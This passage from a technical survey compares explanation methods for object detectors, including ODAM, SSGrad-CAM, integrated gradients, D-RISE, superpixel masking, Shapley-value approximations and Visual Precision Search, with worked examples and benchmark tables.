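ODAM scores high on the pointing game partly because of the layer it takes its features from. For FCOS and Faster R-CNN, it uses the output of the neck. The second stage of Faster R-CNN uses only the features inside a proposal, so the gradient of its score is zero everywhere else in that layer. FCOS's head is a small stack of convolutions, so a score depends mainly on nearby positions. In both cases the heat has to fall on or near the object. But as with CAM, the evidence may come from further away. For example, if the water around a boat affects the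 score through a position on the hull, ODAM highlights the hull.

The scores also cover only detections with an IoU above 0.9, where the box was almost perfect, so they are little evidence of how well ODAM explains poor boxes.

ODAM's speed is less open to dispute. One explanation takes about 2 milliseconds, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image with FCOS. In a separate test on an older graphics card, running Faster R-CNN and explaining one detection took 0.21 seconds with ODAM and 81 seconds with BBAM, which searches for a small mask that preserves the detection. In *EIVE*, Xiang, Li and Dai (2026) still count the extra gradient computation as a drawback and derive their maps from a detection transformer's attention instead.

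### SSGrad-CAM and its successor

Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM (SSGrad-CAM, 2022) solves the problem of the two people differently. It keeps Grad-CAM's single weight $\alpha_k$ for each channel and multiplies the result by a "space map", the size of the gradient at each position relative to its maximum in that channel:

$$L=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\circ S_k\Big),\qquad S_k=\frac{|\partial Y/\partial A^k|}{\max|\partial Y/\partial A^k|}$$

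For the first person, this gives (0.5, 0), the same pattern as multiplying position by position. The two approaches differ when more activation in a channel would raise the score in one place and lower it in another. With activations of (1, 1) and a gradient of (−1, 3), ODAM without the blur gives (0, 3) after the ReLU. SSGrad-CAM averages the gradient to 1 and uses a space map of (0.33, 1), so its final map is also (0.33, 1). It highlights the first position even though more activation there would lower the score.

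*Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++* (Yamauchi, 2024) changes how channels are weighted. Averaging the gradients over all positions, as Grad-CAM does, favours patterns that cover a large area. In an example from *Grad-CAM++*, three channels are active on 15, 4 and 2 of a feature map's 80 positions, so Grad-CAM weights them 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smaller patterns fade from the heatmap, although they are also evidence for the object. SSGrad-CAM++ counteracts this with a weighted sum of the positive gradients. It computes the weights from higher derivatives and accounts for which positions a detection draws its features from. For a detected teddy bear, the earlier SSGrad-CAM highlighted a small area near the nose, while SSGrad-CAM++ also strongly highlighted the eyes and ears.

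Yamauchi tested the methods on Faster R-CNN and found SSGrad-CAM++ best on deletion and insertion. In *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map*, Xia, Zhao and Chan (2025) tested several of these methods on FCOS. The table gives both sets of results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Deletion, Faster R-CNN (Yamauchi) | Insertion, Faster R-CNN (Yamauchi) | Deletion, FCOS (Xia and colleagues) | Insertion, FCOS (Xia and colleagues) |
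|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 20.1 | 65.0 | 94.9 | 9.4 |
| SSGrad-CAM | 7.1 | 91.6 | 64.9 | 25.7 |
| SSGrad-CAM++ | 5.5 | 94.2 | 60.8 | 26.9 |
| ODAM | 11.3 | 74.5 | 61.3 | 46.1 |

On Faster R-CNN, ODAM does worse than both SSGrad-CAM methods. On FCOS, it does far better than both on insertion and about as well as SSGrad-CAM++ on deletion. The detectors and tests differ. For example, Xia and colleagues delete or restore only as many pixels as the object's box contains, and use only images with several detected objects. In Yamauchi's test, even Grad-CAM++ beat ODAM on both measures, although it did much worse than ODAM in Zhao and Chan's. In each comparison, the research group's own methods did best. The results don't support a general ranking of these methods, although Grad-CAM consistently did poorly.

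Xia and colleagues' main proposal is a map that compares one object with its neighbours. They compute ODAM's combined map for every detection without the blur, rescale each to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the highest value that any other object has at the same position:

$$\Delta_i=\hat H_i-\max_{n\neq i}\hat H_n$$

In an image of a person on a horse, the person's legs counted mainly towards the person in FCOS and DETR, but about equally towards the person and the horse in Faster R-CNN. Each object's map was rescaled relative to its own highest value, so similar values in the two maps could still reflect effects of different sizes on the two scores.

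The subtraction separates objects. Deleting the pixels that the difference map ranked highest left the average score of the other objects at 99.0, compared with 96.1 for ODAM. But the subtraction also removes evidence that two detections share, even if both depend heavily on it. The map therefore shows what distinguishes a detection from its neighbours, which can be only part of what the detection relies on.

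### Gradients with respect to pixels

All of these maps start out as coarse as the feature map. Gwon and Howell (2023), in *ODSmoothGrad*, follow the gradient all the way back to the pixels. They take its absolute value and, for each pixel, the largest value among the three colours. The resulting map $M$ is detailed but noisy, so they average it over 20 copies of the image with different random noise added:

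$$\bar M(x)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20}M(x+\varepsilon_n)$$

This averaging is an existing technique called SmoothGrad. It is enough for a classifier, but a detector may return a different list of boxes for each noisy copy, so Gwon and Howell match boxes between copies by requiring an IoU of at least 0.7. They make separate maps for the class and each side of the box. They tested the method on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN.

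To check the maps for the sides, they divided each object's annotated outline into thirds and measured how much of the highlighted area for the left side lay in the left third and how much in the middle. They did the same for the other sides. The highlighted areas overlapped substantially with the expected thirds. This tests plausibility, because it assumes that the evidence for a side lies near that side. Ren and colleagues had noted that an object's middle can be enough to infer its rough extent, and a faithful map of a detection that relied on the middle would fail the test.

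Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect. A bright pixel in an ODSmoothGrad map shows that the output is sensitive to that pixel in the input image, but not whether brightening the input pixel would raise or lower the score.

### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes only small changes around the present input, which can make an important feature look irrelevant. Suppose a "car" score rises with a wheel activation $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat:

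$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

At $x=2$ the score is 1 and the gradient is 0. Multiplying gradient by activation gives 0, as if the wheel did not matter, yet without the wheel the score would be 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function to show what is wrong with plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from there to the actual input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change:

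$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 2 gives the wheel an attribution of 1, which is the whole score.

The attributions add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so two networks with the same outputs for every input get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP lacks this second property. In practice, integrated gradients approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

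Methods that satisfy completeness can still give different attributions. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are 0. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which changes the inputs one at a time and averages over all orders, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective. They defend the straight line from baseline to input, which integrated gradients follows, as the only single path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, accepts that this makes integrated gradients a canonical choice, but adds that the proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance.

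The baseline also affects the attributions. With a black baseline, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the pixels of a black cat get no attribution even if the detector depends on them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's score is near zero, so that the attributions account for the score itself. This makes sense for a class score, but a box coordinate has no comparable neutral value, since zero is the edge of the image.

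### ODAM's hidden baseline

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, a preprint submitted to the IEEE, Cui and Fan (2026) use integrated gradients to argue that ODAM is unsound. ODAM has been peer reviewed twice, for a 2023 conference paper and for a longer journal version, Zhao, Hsiao and Chan's *Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination*.

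Cui and Fan's starting point is mathematical. Suppose that someone applies integrated gradients to a feature map $A$, with a baseline of zero everywhere, and approximates the integral with a single step at the end of the path. The result is:

$$A\circ\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}$$

This is ODAM before the blur, the sum over channels and the ReLU, so Cui and Fan are right that ODAM is close to a one-step version of integrated gradients, though their account leaves out the blur. They also describe ODAM as an application of LayerCAM, an earlier method for classifiers. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), LayerCAM discards negative gradients before multiplying, while HiResCAM keeps them. ODAM also keeps them, so it is closer to HiResCAM.

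Because the formula takes only one step, it can be badly wrong when the network is strongly nonlinear, as in the wheel example, where it gives 0 instead of 1. ODAM also has a baseline of zero activation, even though Zhao and Chan never chose one. Suppose that an output depends on one activation as $Y=3A+2$, and $A$ is 4. The output is 14 and gradient times activation is 12, the difference from the output of 2 at $A=0$. If a black image produces an activation of 1 and so an output of 5, integrated gradients with the black image as baseline gives 9. Both figures are correct because they measure the change in output from different baselines.

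Cui and Fan object that ODAM compares against an all-zero feature map, which may not correspond to any image. They instead run a black image through the network and use its features as the baseline. DETR still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, so their method explains the difference between those outputs and the outputs for the original image. If the right side of a cat's box is at 300 pixels in the original image, and the same object query gives 220 for the black image, the attributions should add up to 80.

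That makes the comparison explicit, but it may not be the comparison a user needs. An engineer who wants to know why a box extends past the cat's tail probably doesn't care where the box would be in the dark. Cui and Fan allow any image as the baseline, so a photograph of the same room without the cat might be more useful. ODAM's implicit baseline may be good enough for someone who only wants to see which regions matter most, though the method doesn't guarantee this.

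### Does a smaller error mean a better explanation?

Cui and Fan applied ODAM and integrated gradients to DETR on 1,194 COCO images and measured the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output they should account for. They ran integrated gradients with 256 steps and reran it with 2,000 where the first result was poor. The errors for the box sides appear to be in pixels.

| Output | ODAM | Integrated gradients, backbone features | Integrated gradients, encoder features |
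|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Left side | 344.9 | 95.9 | 29.3 |
| Top side | 160.3 | 59.0 | 19.0 |
| Right side | 176.7 | 98.7 | 30.1 |
| Bottom side | 341.4 | 48.7 | 15.0 |

ODAM's error for the class probability is nearly 1, the most a probability can change, so its values can't be read as literal shares of the output. Cui and Fan acknowledge that the comparison is not strictly fair because the methods have different baselines. Integrated gradients was also far from exact with backbone features, and it took roughly 40 to 90 times as long as ODAM.

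They propose this error as a replacement for deletion, insertion and comparisons with human annotations, all of which they consider flawed. The error mainly measures how accurately a method approximates the integral, and a small error is not enough to show that a map is faithful. A method that assigned the entire change to the top-left corner of every image would have an error of zero. Multiplying every value in a good map by ten would make the error much larger without changing which regions rank highest. The error is a useful check on integrated gradients, where a large error means too few steps, but a poor way to choose between different kinds of map.

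### The signs of the coordinates

According to Cui and Fan, ODAM explains a box by taking $x_1$, $y_1$, $-x_2$ and $-y_2$ as its outputs, which they call a mistake based on a false intuition. Increasing any of these quantities shrinks the box. Zhao and Chan describe the opposite convention for FCOS, where positive values enlarge the box, but Cui and Fan tested on DETR.

Changing the sign of an output only changes the sign of every attribution, so no information is lost until the ReLU removes the negative values. Suppose that one feature moves the right side 30 pixels to the right and another moves it 50 pixels to the left. After the ReLU, a map for $x_2$ keeps only the first feature, and a map for $-x_2$ keeps only the second. Either map is a valid explanation of what pushes the side in a given direction. The sign is wrong only if the map is meant to explain the coordinate's actual change,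 which here is −20, but in that case the ReLU is also wrong, whichever sign is used. Cui and Fan avoid the problem by keeping both signs and showing them in different colours.

From their maps, Cui and Fan also conclude that the whole image contributes to each coordinate of a DETR box, whereas Zhao and Chan had emphasised the object's extremities. In one example, the bottom of a cat's box depended on the upper parts of the feet as well as the tips of the paws. A map that keeps only positive values can differ in this way from one that also keeps negative values, even if both are calculated correctly.

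### Which layer to explain

DETR has no neck, so Zhao and Chan made their maps of it from the backbone's output. Cui and Fan consider these features too early, because the encoder has yet to process them. Part of this criticism is well supported. With more layers between the features and the output, their relationship tends to be more nonlinear, so a single step is likely to be less accurate. In VGG, an image classifier, a one-step method that kept negative gradients had an error of 9.28 at the first of five stages and 0.87 at the last. The error of integrated gradients stayed below 0.19 at every stage.

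Otherwise, the choice of layer depends on the purpose of the map. Cui and Fan argue that features from any layer can fully account for an output, which is hard to reconcile with calling the backbone's features inappropriate. They prefer later features because these are closer to the model's final representation of the image. But in DETR's encoder, every position exchanges information with every other, so a high value on the cat may reflect evidence from the sofa. Backbone features are less mixed, so they are a safer guide to where in the image the evidence was. A map made from encoder features better shows what the decoder used.

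Cui and Fan also note that Zhao and Chan used a simplified demonstration version of DETR. When they applied ODAM to the class scores of the standard model, its maps looked worse.

Cui and Fan have so far run their own method on only one detector, DETR. Integrated gradients needs the same output to exist all along the path from the baseline to the image. DETR provides this with its fixed set of object queries, but the lists of boxes from FCOS and Faster R-CNN change as the image changes. For FCOS, they suggest using the raw predictions, which exist at every position for every image. Faster R-CNN is harder because its second stage works on proposals that depend on the image, so they propose starting from its fixed convolutional features instead.

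## Explaining one detection by masking the image

Gradient methods need access to a detector's internals, and their maps change with the choice of layer and baseline. Masking needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a commercial detector whose weights are secret. An experimenter hides part of the image, runs the detector again and checks how the detection changes. If hiding the water makes a boat detection disappear, the detector probably relied on the water. But a detailed map takes thousands of runs, and the detector has to process images with parts blacked out.

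### How D-RISE works

*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which extends RISE, a method for classifiers. RISE covers the image with random masks, weights each mask by the class probability the classifier outputs for the masked image, and sums the weighted masks. A detector outputs a list of boxes instead of one set of probabilities, so D-RISE needs a different weight.

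Each mask starts as a grid of 16 × 16 cells. D-RISE keeps each cell with probability 0.5 and hides the rest. It enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smoothing the transitions between cells. It then crops the grid at a random offset, so the cell borders fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image by the mask turns the hidden areas black.

The detector then runs on every masked image. D-RISE compares each candidate detection $j$ with the target detection $t$ by their boxes $L$, their lists of class probabilities $P$, and the candidate's objectness $O_j$, which is the probability that its box contains an object of any class:

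$$s(t,j)=\text{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they have no class in common. For detectors without an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, D-RISE leaves out the last factor. One low factor makes the product low, so a box in the right place with the wrong label gets a low similarity.

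The highest similarity among the candidates becomes the weight $w_i$ of mask $M_i$, and the heat map is the weighted sum of the masks:

$$w_i=\max_j s(t,j),\qquad H=\sum_i w_i M_i$$

For example, suppose an image has two regions, A and B, and the detector has no objectness score. With only A visible, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.8 and a class similarity of 0.9, so the mask's weight is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. With only B visible, the weight is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The weight is 0.95 with both visible and 0 with neither. A is visible in the masks with weights 0.72 and 0.95, so its total is 1.67. B's total is 0.12 + 0.95 = 1.07, so the map has a higher value at A.

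The target is only a box with a label, so it can also be an object that the detector missed. In that case, a gradient method would have no output to start from. The same set of masked images works for every detection in the picture.

### D-RISE's scores and cost

Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on all of YOLOv3's detections in COCO's validation images. They scored the pointing game once with the annotated boxes and once with the tighter object outlines.

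| Method | Pointing game, boxes | Pointing game, outlines | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.523 | 0.421 | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 0.966 | 0.846 | 0.044 | 0.562 |

(A poster by Petsiuk and colleagues swaps the two pointing-game columns. The order here must be the right one, because an outline lies inside its box and the box score therefore can't be the lower of the two.)

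D-RISE did best on every measure, though barely ahead of plain gradients on deletion. The deletion and insertion tests favour it because they track the same similarity that D-RISE uses to weight its masks, while the other two methods explained only the class probability. Petsiuk and colleagues added a user study, a test with randomised weights and an experiment with artificial markers.

Some of the maps highlighted areas outside the box, such as the poles for a pair of skis or the tap for a sink. ODAM's maps of FCOS and Faster R-CNN are less suited to showing such areas because they can only highlight areas on or near the object.

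With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. Those times cover all the detections in the image, but D-RISE is still far slower than ODAM.

### Why D-RISE failed in crowds

In Zhao and Chan's test with FCOS, D-RISE's pointing-game score fell from 82.6% on COCO to 1.5% on CrowdHuman, where the class probabilities give little information.

With one class, each list of probabilities has a single entry, and the cosine similarity of two positive numbers is always 1. A candidate with a "person" score of 0.9 therefore gets the same class similarity as one with a score of 0.05. FCOS has no objectness score, so unless something else takes its place, IoU is the only factor left in the formula.

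Suppose a mask hides the target person completely, but the box of the man beside her has an IoU of 0.6 with hers. The mask still gets a weight of at least 0.6. If this happens with most masks, the weights are similar and the map is nearly flat. Zhao and Chan's other results fit this explanation. Only 1.7% of D-RISE's heat on CrowdHuman lay inside the person's box. If the heat was spread almost evenly, the average box covered about 1.7% of the image, and a random point would have hit the right person about as often as D-RISE's hottest point did.

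D-RISE can still work without the class term. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* because the standard interface of YOLOv8 reports only the most likely class for each box. They weighted masks by IoU times the score that the interface does report. In images of a table where a robot assembles battery kits, D-RISE's hottest point was always on the correct battery. For RISE, which ignores the position of the box, this was true for 1.4% of the batteries.

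That dataset has only seven images, and batteries on a table probably overlap less than people in a crowd. Still, the result suggests that D-RISE can distinguish similar objects if its weight includes the detector's confidence.

### The size of the masked areas

Zhao and Chan also found that a 16 × 16 grid gave a better map for a baseball bat than for a person. Small cells rarely hide enough of a large object to affect its detection, while large cells hide a small object together with its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 30 × 30 grid for some of their pictures, and these finer maps had more speckles because a finer grid needs more masks for a good estimate.

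In an extreme case, Andres and colleagues slid a single black window, 32 or 64 pixels wide, across images of people working with a robot arm. This produced maps for the robot's gripper but none for the people, presumably because the detector could always find a person from the parts left visible.

Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Better Explanations for Object Detection* that D-RISE gave good results only when they tuned its settings to each object. This is impractical for a large dataset, since nobody knows the size of the relevant features beforehand. They add that grid-based masks work best for rectangular objects.

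### Masks that follow the image

Several methods therefore hide superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Superpixel borders tend to follow the edges in the image.

SODEx turns the detector into a yes-or-no classifier for the object in question so that it can apply LIME, an explanation method for classifiers. LIME hides random superpixels and fits a linear model to the results. The model's weights show which superpixels matter. Andres and colleagues introduced D-MFPP, which keeps D-RISE's similarity and weighted sum but hides superpixels of several sizes. BODEM starts by masking large areas, then refines the important ones. It needs only box coordinates, so it also works with detectors that report no scores.

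Truong and colleagues' method, D-CLOSE, makes a separate map at each of five levels, from 150 superpixels to 2,400, with 800 masks per level. It divides each pixel's total by the number of times the pixel was visible, which corrects for uneven sampling. It then fuses the maps $S_1$ to $S_5$ in four steps:

$$A_1=(S_1+S_2)\,S_2,\qquad A_k=(A_{k-1}+S_{k+1})\,S_{k+1}$$

*D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines superpixel masks with D-RISE's random masks. It compares four methods on YOLOv8's confident detections in COCO's validation images, using versions of the deletion and insertion metrics that count only detections overlapping the original one. The first four columns of results are for 5,000 masks.

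| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game | Heat inside the box | Pointing game with 500 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.228 | 0.831 | 91.1% | 13.2% | 73.6% |
| D-MFPP | 0.118 | 0.858 | 98.4% | 14.4% | 96.8% |
| D-CLOSE | 0.139 | 0.856 | 97.4% | 48.4% | 96.1% |
| D-CRISP, 25% random masks | 0.119 | 0.859 | 97.4% | 13.8% | 91.5% |

All three superpixel methods beat D-RISE on every measure, and D-MFPP did so even with a tenth of the masks. In the pointing game, D-RISE scored 94% for small objects but only 81% for medium-sized ones and 86% for large ones, while D-MFPP scored at least 98% for every size. This fits the idea that a fixed grid suits only some object sizes. In Andres and colleagues' earlier test with the robot arm, D-MFPP did better than D-RISE on this version of deletion with 500 masks but worse with 1,000 or more, though that test used only 18 images.

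Andres and Del Ser present D-CRISP as an alternative to D-MFPP that needs less computation, because it can reuse its random masks for every image. However, their timings cover only creating the masks, not running the detector on the masked images. Using fewer masks shortens both steps. With 500 masks each, D-MFPP outperformed D-CRISP on all four measures.

D-CLOSE's 48.4% stands out, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness. Andres and Del Ser attribute it to the fusion step, which they believe favours the maps with large superpixels. The multiplication would have a similar effect even if all five maps were identical. Suppose every map has a value of 0.6 on the object and 0.4 elsewhere, and the object fills a tenth of the image. Then 14% of the heat is on the object. The four steps change the values to 0.86 and 0.27, which raises that share to 26%. The pixels' ranking has not changed, so the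 deletion and insertion scores would stay the same.

Truong and colleagues' results show this pattern. Adding the fusion step raised the share of heat inside the box from 13.4% to 35.5%, while the difference between insertion and deletion rose only from 87.4 to 88.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

Superpixels can also produce misleading maps. In one image, YOLOv8 detected a person's reflection in a mirror. The superpixel methods tended to highlight the whole mirror, although the person took up less than about 30% of it. D-RISE focused on the head. A superpixel can contain both relevant and irrelevant pixels, and the map can't separate pixels that the masks always hide together.

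### Shapley values

D-RISE also gives heat to regions that have no effect. Suppose that the image with regions A and B also has a region C, which the detector ignores. There are now eight possible masks, and each of the four weights occurs twice, once with C visible and once with C hidden. The totals are 3.34 for A, 2.14 for B and 1.79 for C. C's total reflects only the average weight of the masks, so the evidence that A and B affect the detection is how far their totals differ from C's. This helps explain why more than four-fifths of D-RISE's heat fell outside the box in Zhao and Chan's test on COCO.

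The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are regions and the payoff is the similarity to the original detection. Let $N$ be the set of all regions and $v(S)$ the similarity when only the regions in $S$ are visible. The value of region $i$ is its average contribution over all the orders in which the regions could appear:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

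In the example, revealing A first adds 0.72, and revealing it after B adds 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83, so A's value is the average, 0.775. B adds 0.12 when revealed first and 0.23 after A, so its value is 0.175. C never adds anything, so its value is 0. The values add up to 0.95, the difference in score between the full image and a black one, so they have the completeness property of integrated gradients. A region that makes the detection less likely gets a negative value, whereas D-RISE's sum cannot be negative.

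An exact calculation needs a run of the detector for every combination of visible regions, which is impossible with more than a few dozen regions. *BSED* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2023) approximates the result with fewer runs. For each region, it takes the average score of the masked images where the region is visible and subtracts the average score of those where it is hidden. For A, this gives (0.72 + 0.95)/2 − (0.12 + 0)/2 = 0.775, which is the exact value. With more regions, the result depends on how much of the rest of the image is visible. BSED therefore repeats the calculation with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image visible and averages the four results.

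BSED also replaces the cosine similarity with the candidate's score for the target class. This keeps the detector's confidence in the product even when there is only one class. The change should help in crowds, but Kuroki and Yamasaki tested BSED only on COCO and PASCAL VOC.

The table gives their results for YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLO, on a tenth of COCO's validation images. D-RISE used BSED's score in this test, so the methods differ only in how they combine the masks. The last column is the average gap between the sum of the attributions and the score they should add up to. That score can't be more than 1.

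| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Gap in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.035 | 0.636 | – |
| BSED, 50% visible | 0.037 | 0.642 | 0.51 |
| BSED, two levels of masking | 0.034 | 0.660 | 0.30 |
| BSED, four levels of masking | 0.034 | 0.667 | 0.18 |

With half the image visible, BSED scored about the same as D-RISE. This is as expected, because subtracting roughly the same amount from every pixel leaves their order unchanged, and deletion and insertion use only the order. Insertion improved modestly with additional levels of masking, but one explanation took 174 seconds, compared with 47 for D-RISE. The last column shows that completeness holds only approximately, even with four levels.

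Kuroki and Yamasaki also measured the average attribution of pixels that had almost no effect. It was 0.33 for D-RISE and about 0.000001 for BSED. They take this as evidence that BSED correctly ignores such pixels, but the two numbers are on different scales. BSED divides a score of at most 1 among all the pixels of an image, so even important pixels get very small values.

### Half-erased images are unnatural

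A detector trained on ordinary photographs has rarely or never seen one with half its area blacked out, so it may behave differently on masked images than on the original. Kuroki and Yamasaki show that D-RISE's map of the same detection can change considerably with the share of the image left visible, and that some settings produce a plainly wrong map. If the masks hide too much, the detector loses the object in nearly every image, and the few weights above zero depend largely on chance. If they hide too little, the detector still finds the object under nearly every mask, so the weights barely differ. The most informative share varied from object to object. Averaging over several shares, as BSED does, makes a bad choice less harmful, but the masked images are still unnatural.

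A mask also adds something to the image. The edge of a black patch can look like the edge of an object, and the patch itself could pass for a screen or a tyre. A drop in similarity may therefore be caused by what the mask added rather than by the evidence it removed.

Suppose a mask covers the right half of a car, and the detector draws a tight box around the left half. The label is still correct, but the IoU with the original box is about 0.5, so the similarity is at most about 0.5. The map will therefore mark the right half as important. The right half does affect the box, because the box covers what is visible, but the map doesn't show which features the detector used to place the box's right side in the original photograph. D-RISE also combines label and box in one number, so its map doesn't show that only the box changed. ODAM avoids this confusion by producing separate maps for the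 class and the four sides of the box.

If the hidden superpixels follow an object's outline closely, they leave a black silhouette of it. In Cao and Johnson's experiment, repainting an object's interior changed its box much less than its class score, so the detector might be able to place the box from the outline alone. The map would then assign too little importance to the hidden region.

The colour of the mask also matters. A black mask barely changes a black cat, just as integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns zero attribution to black pixels. Other masking methods blur the hidden area, fill it with noise or paint in plausible content. Painted-in content looks the most natural, but it can restore the evidence the mask was meant to remove. If the algorithm fills the area around a boat with new water, the model will probably still detect the boat, and the original water will seem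 unimportant.

The deletion and insertion metrics share this weakness, so a masking method can score well on them partly because it has already measured how the detector reacts to black patches.

### Replacing the random masks

Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad list FSOD among the notable explanation methods for detectors. It trains a second network to produce the explanation map directly, so a new image no longer needs thousands of masked copies. Most of the computation happens during training, which is worthwhile for explaining many detections by the same detector. However, the map is only a prediction of how the detector would respond to masking. It could be wrong without showing any sign of error on images unlike those used to train the second network, so it is worth checking some maps by masking the image.

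BBAM also uses no random masks, but it searches for a new mask for each detection. It starts with one mask and uses gradients to adjust it step by step, to hide as much of the image as possible while keeping the label and box nearly the same. This requires access to the detector's weights, so BBAM does not work on a commercial model whose weights are secret. It was also slow in Zhao and Chan's speed test.

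BBAM shows one small region that is enough for the detection, but there may be others. If either the front or the back of a car would be enough, BBAM can keep the front and hide the back, while D-RISE would highlight both. Unnatural images are also a greater risk with BBAM, because its search can settle on a pattern of holes that happens to keep the score high, whether or not the visible pixels were important in the original photograph.

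## Searching for the image regions that suffice for a detection

D-RISE's map shows how much each region helps on average over thousands of random masks. A search can instead find a specific small set of regions that, shown alone, is enough for the detector to find the object again, or a small set whose removal from the full image makes the detector miss the object. The two sets can differ. For example, if either the front or the back of a car is enough, the detector still finds the car when only one of them is removed.

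Unlike BBAM, the search methods below need only the detector's outputs. They divide the image into regions and try combinations of them. An image with 100 regions has about 10³⁰ combinations, so these methods use a greedy search, which builds up a set by adding the region that improves the score most at each step.

### Visual Precision Search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, designed such a search mainly for Grounding DINO and Florence-2. It divides the image into 100 superpixels and ranks them for one target, a box $b$ with a class label. Suppose that only the superpixels in a set $S$ are visible and the rest are black. The detector then returns boxes $b_i$, each with a confidence $p_i$ for the target class. The clue score is:

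$$s(S)=\max_i \text{IoU}(b,b_i)\cdot p_i$$

The score is high if the visible superpixels are enough to find the object. It includes boxes below the detector's usual confidence threshold, so it can still guide the search when very little of the image is visible.

The collaboration score is $1-s(V\setminus S)$, where $V$ is the set of all superpixels. It is high if removing $S$ from the full image destroys the detection. The search adds up the two scores:

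$$F(S)=s(S)+1-s(V\setminus S)$$

The search starts with no superpixels. At each step, it tries adding each remaining superpixel and keeps the one that gives the highest $F$, until it has ranked them all.

For example, suppose a picture of a car has three regions: front, back and sky. The clue score is 0.9 whenever the front or the back is visible and 0 otherwise. The front and the back each have $F$ = 0.9 + 1 − 0.9 = 1 on their own, so the search might start with the front. Adding the sky leaves $F$ at 1, but adding the back raises it to 0.9 + 1 − 0 = 1.9 because only the sky is left in the rest of the image, so the search adds the back second. With the clue score alone, the back and the sky would have tied at 0.9.

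To turn the ranking into a heat map, Chen and colleagues give the first superpixel a fixed value, then lower the value at each step by the size of the change in $F$. In the example, the front gets 0 and the back gets −0.9. The sky also gets −0.9, because adding it last does not change $F$. The map would show the back and the sky as equally unimportant, although the back is as useful as the front, so the ranking is a better guide to importance than the colours.

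Chen and colleagues use the annotator's box and label as the target, not the detector's own box. If the detector's box is slightly too wide, the ranking shows which regions bring it close to the annotator's box, but it may not show what caused the extra width.

### Results on correct detections

The table shows results for objects that Grounding DINO found correctly. RefCOCO contains phrases that each refer to one object in an image. LVIS has 1,203 classes, and this test used only the rare ones.

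| Method | Insertion, COCO | Deletion, COCO | Insertion, RefCOCO | Deletion, RefCOCO | Insertion, LVIS | Deletion, LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.153 | 0.375 | 0.424 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| ODAM | 0.310 | 0.052 | 0.478 | 0.272 | 0.201 | 0.041 |
| D-RISE | 0.441 | 0.040 | 0.618 | 0.161 | 0.281 | 0.029 |
| Visual Precision Search | 0.546 | 0.038 | 0.742 | 0.125 | 0.370 | 0.028 |

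Visual Precision Search did best throughout. It had a clear lead on insertion but was only slightly ahead of D-RISE on deletion on COCO and LVIS. Its highest-scoring point was on the object 98.9% of the time on COCO, compared with 95.0% for D-RISE and 54.3% for ODAM. It also beat D-RISE and ODAM on insertion and deletion for four older detectors (Mask R-CNN, YOLOv3, FCOS and SSD).

As with D-RISE, the insertion and deletion tests favour the method because they track the score it uses, here the clue score. Chen and colleagues showed this by testing each score alone. With only the clue score, insertion on COCO was 0.537, nearly as good as with both scores, but deletion was 0.080, twice as bad as D-RISE's. With only the collaboration score, deletion was 0.038 but insertion fell to 0.363. The regions that suffice for a detection evidently often differ from those necessary for it.

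The prompt can change how image regions are ranked even when the box stays the same. Chen and colleagues explained the same person's box in one photograph for two phrases. For "blue guy", another person in white clothes ranked below the background, while the map for "right person" highlighted only the correct person.

Florence-2 gives no confidence scores for its boxes, so the search has to rely on IoU alone, and the result explains the box's position more than its label.

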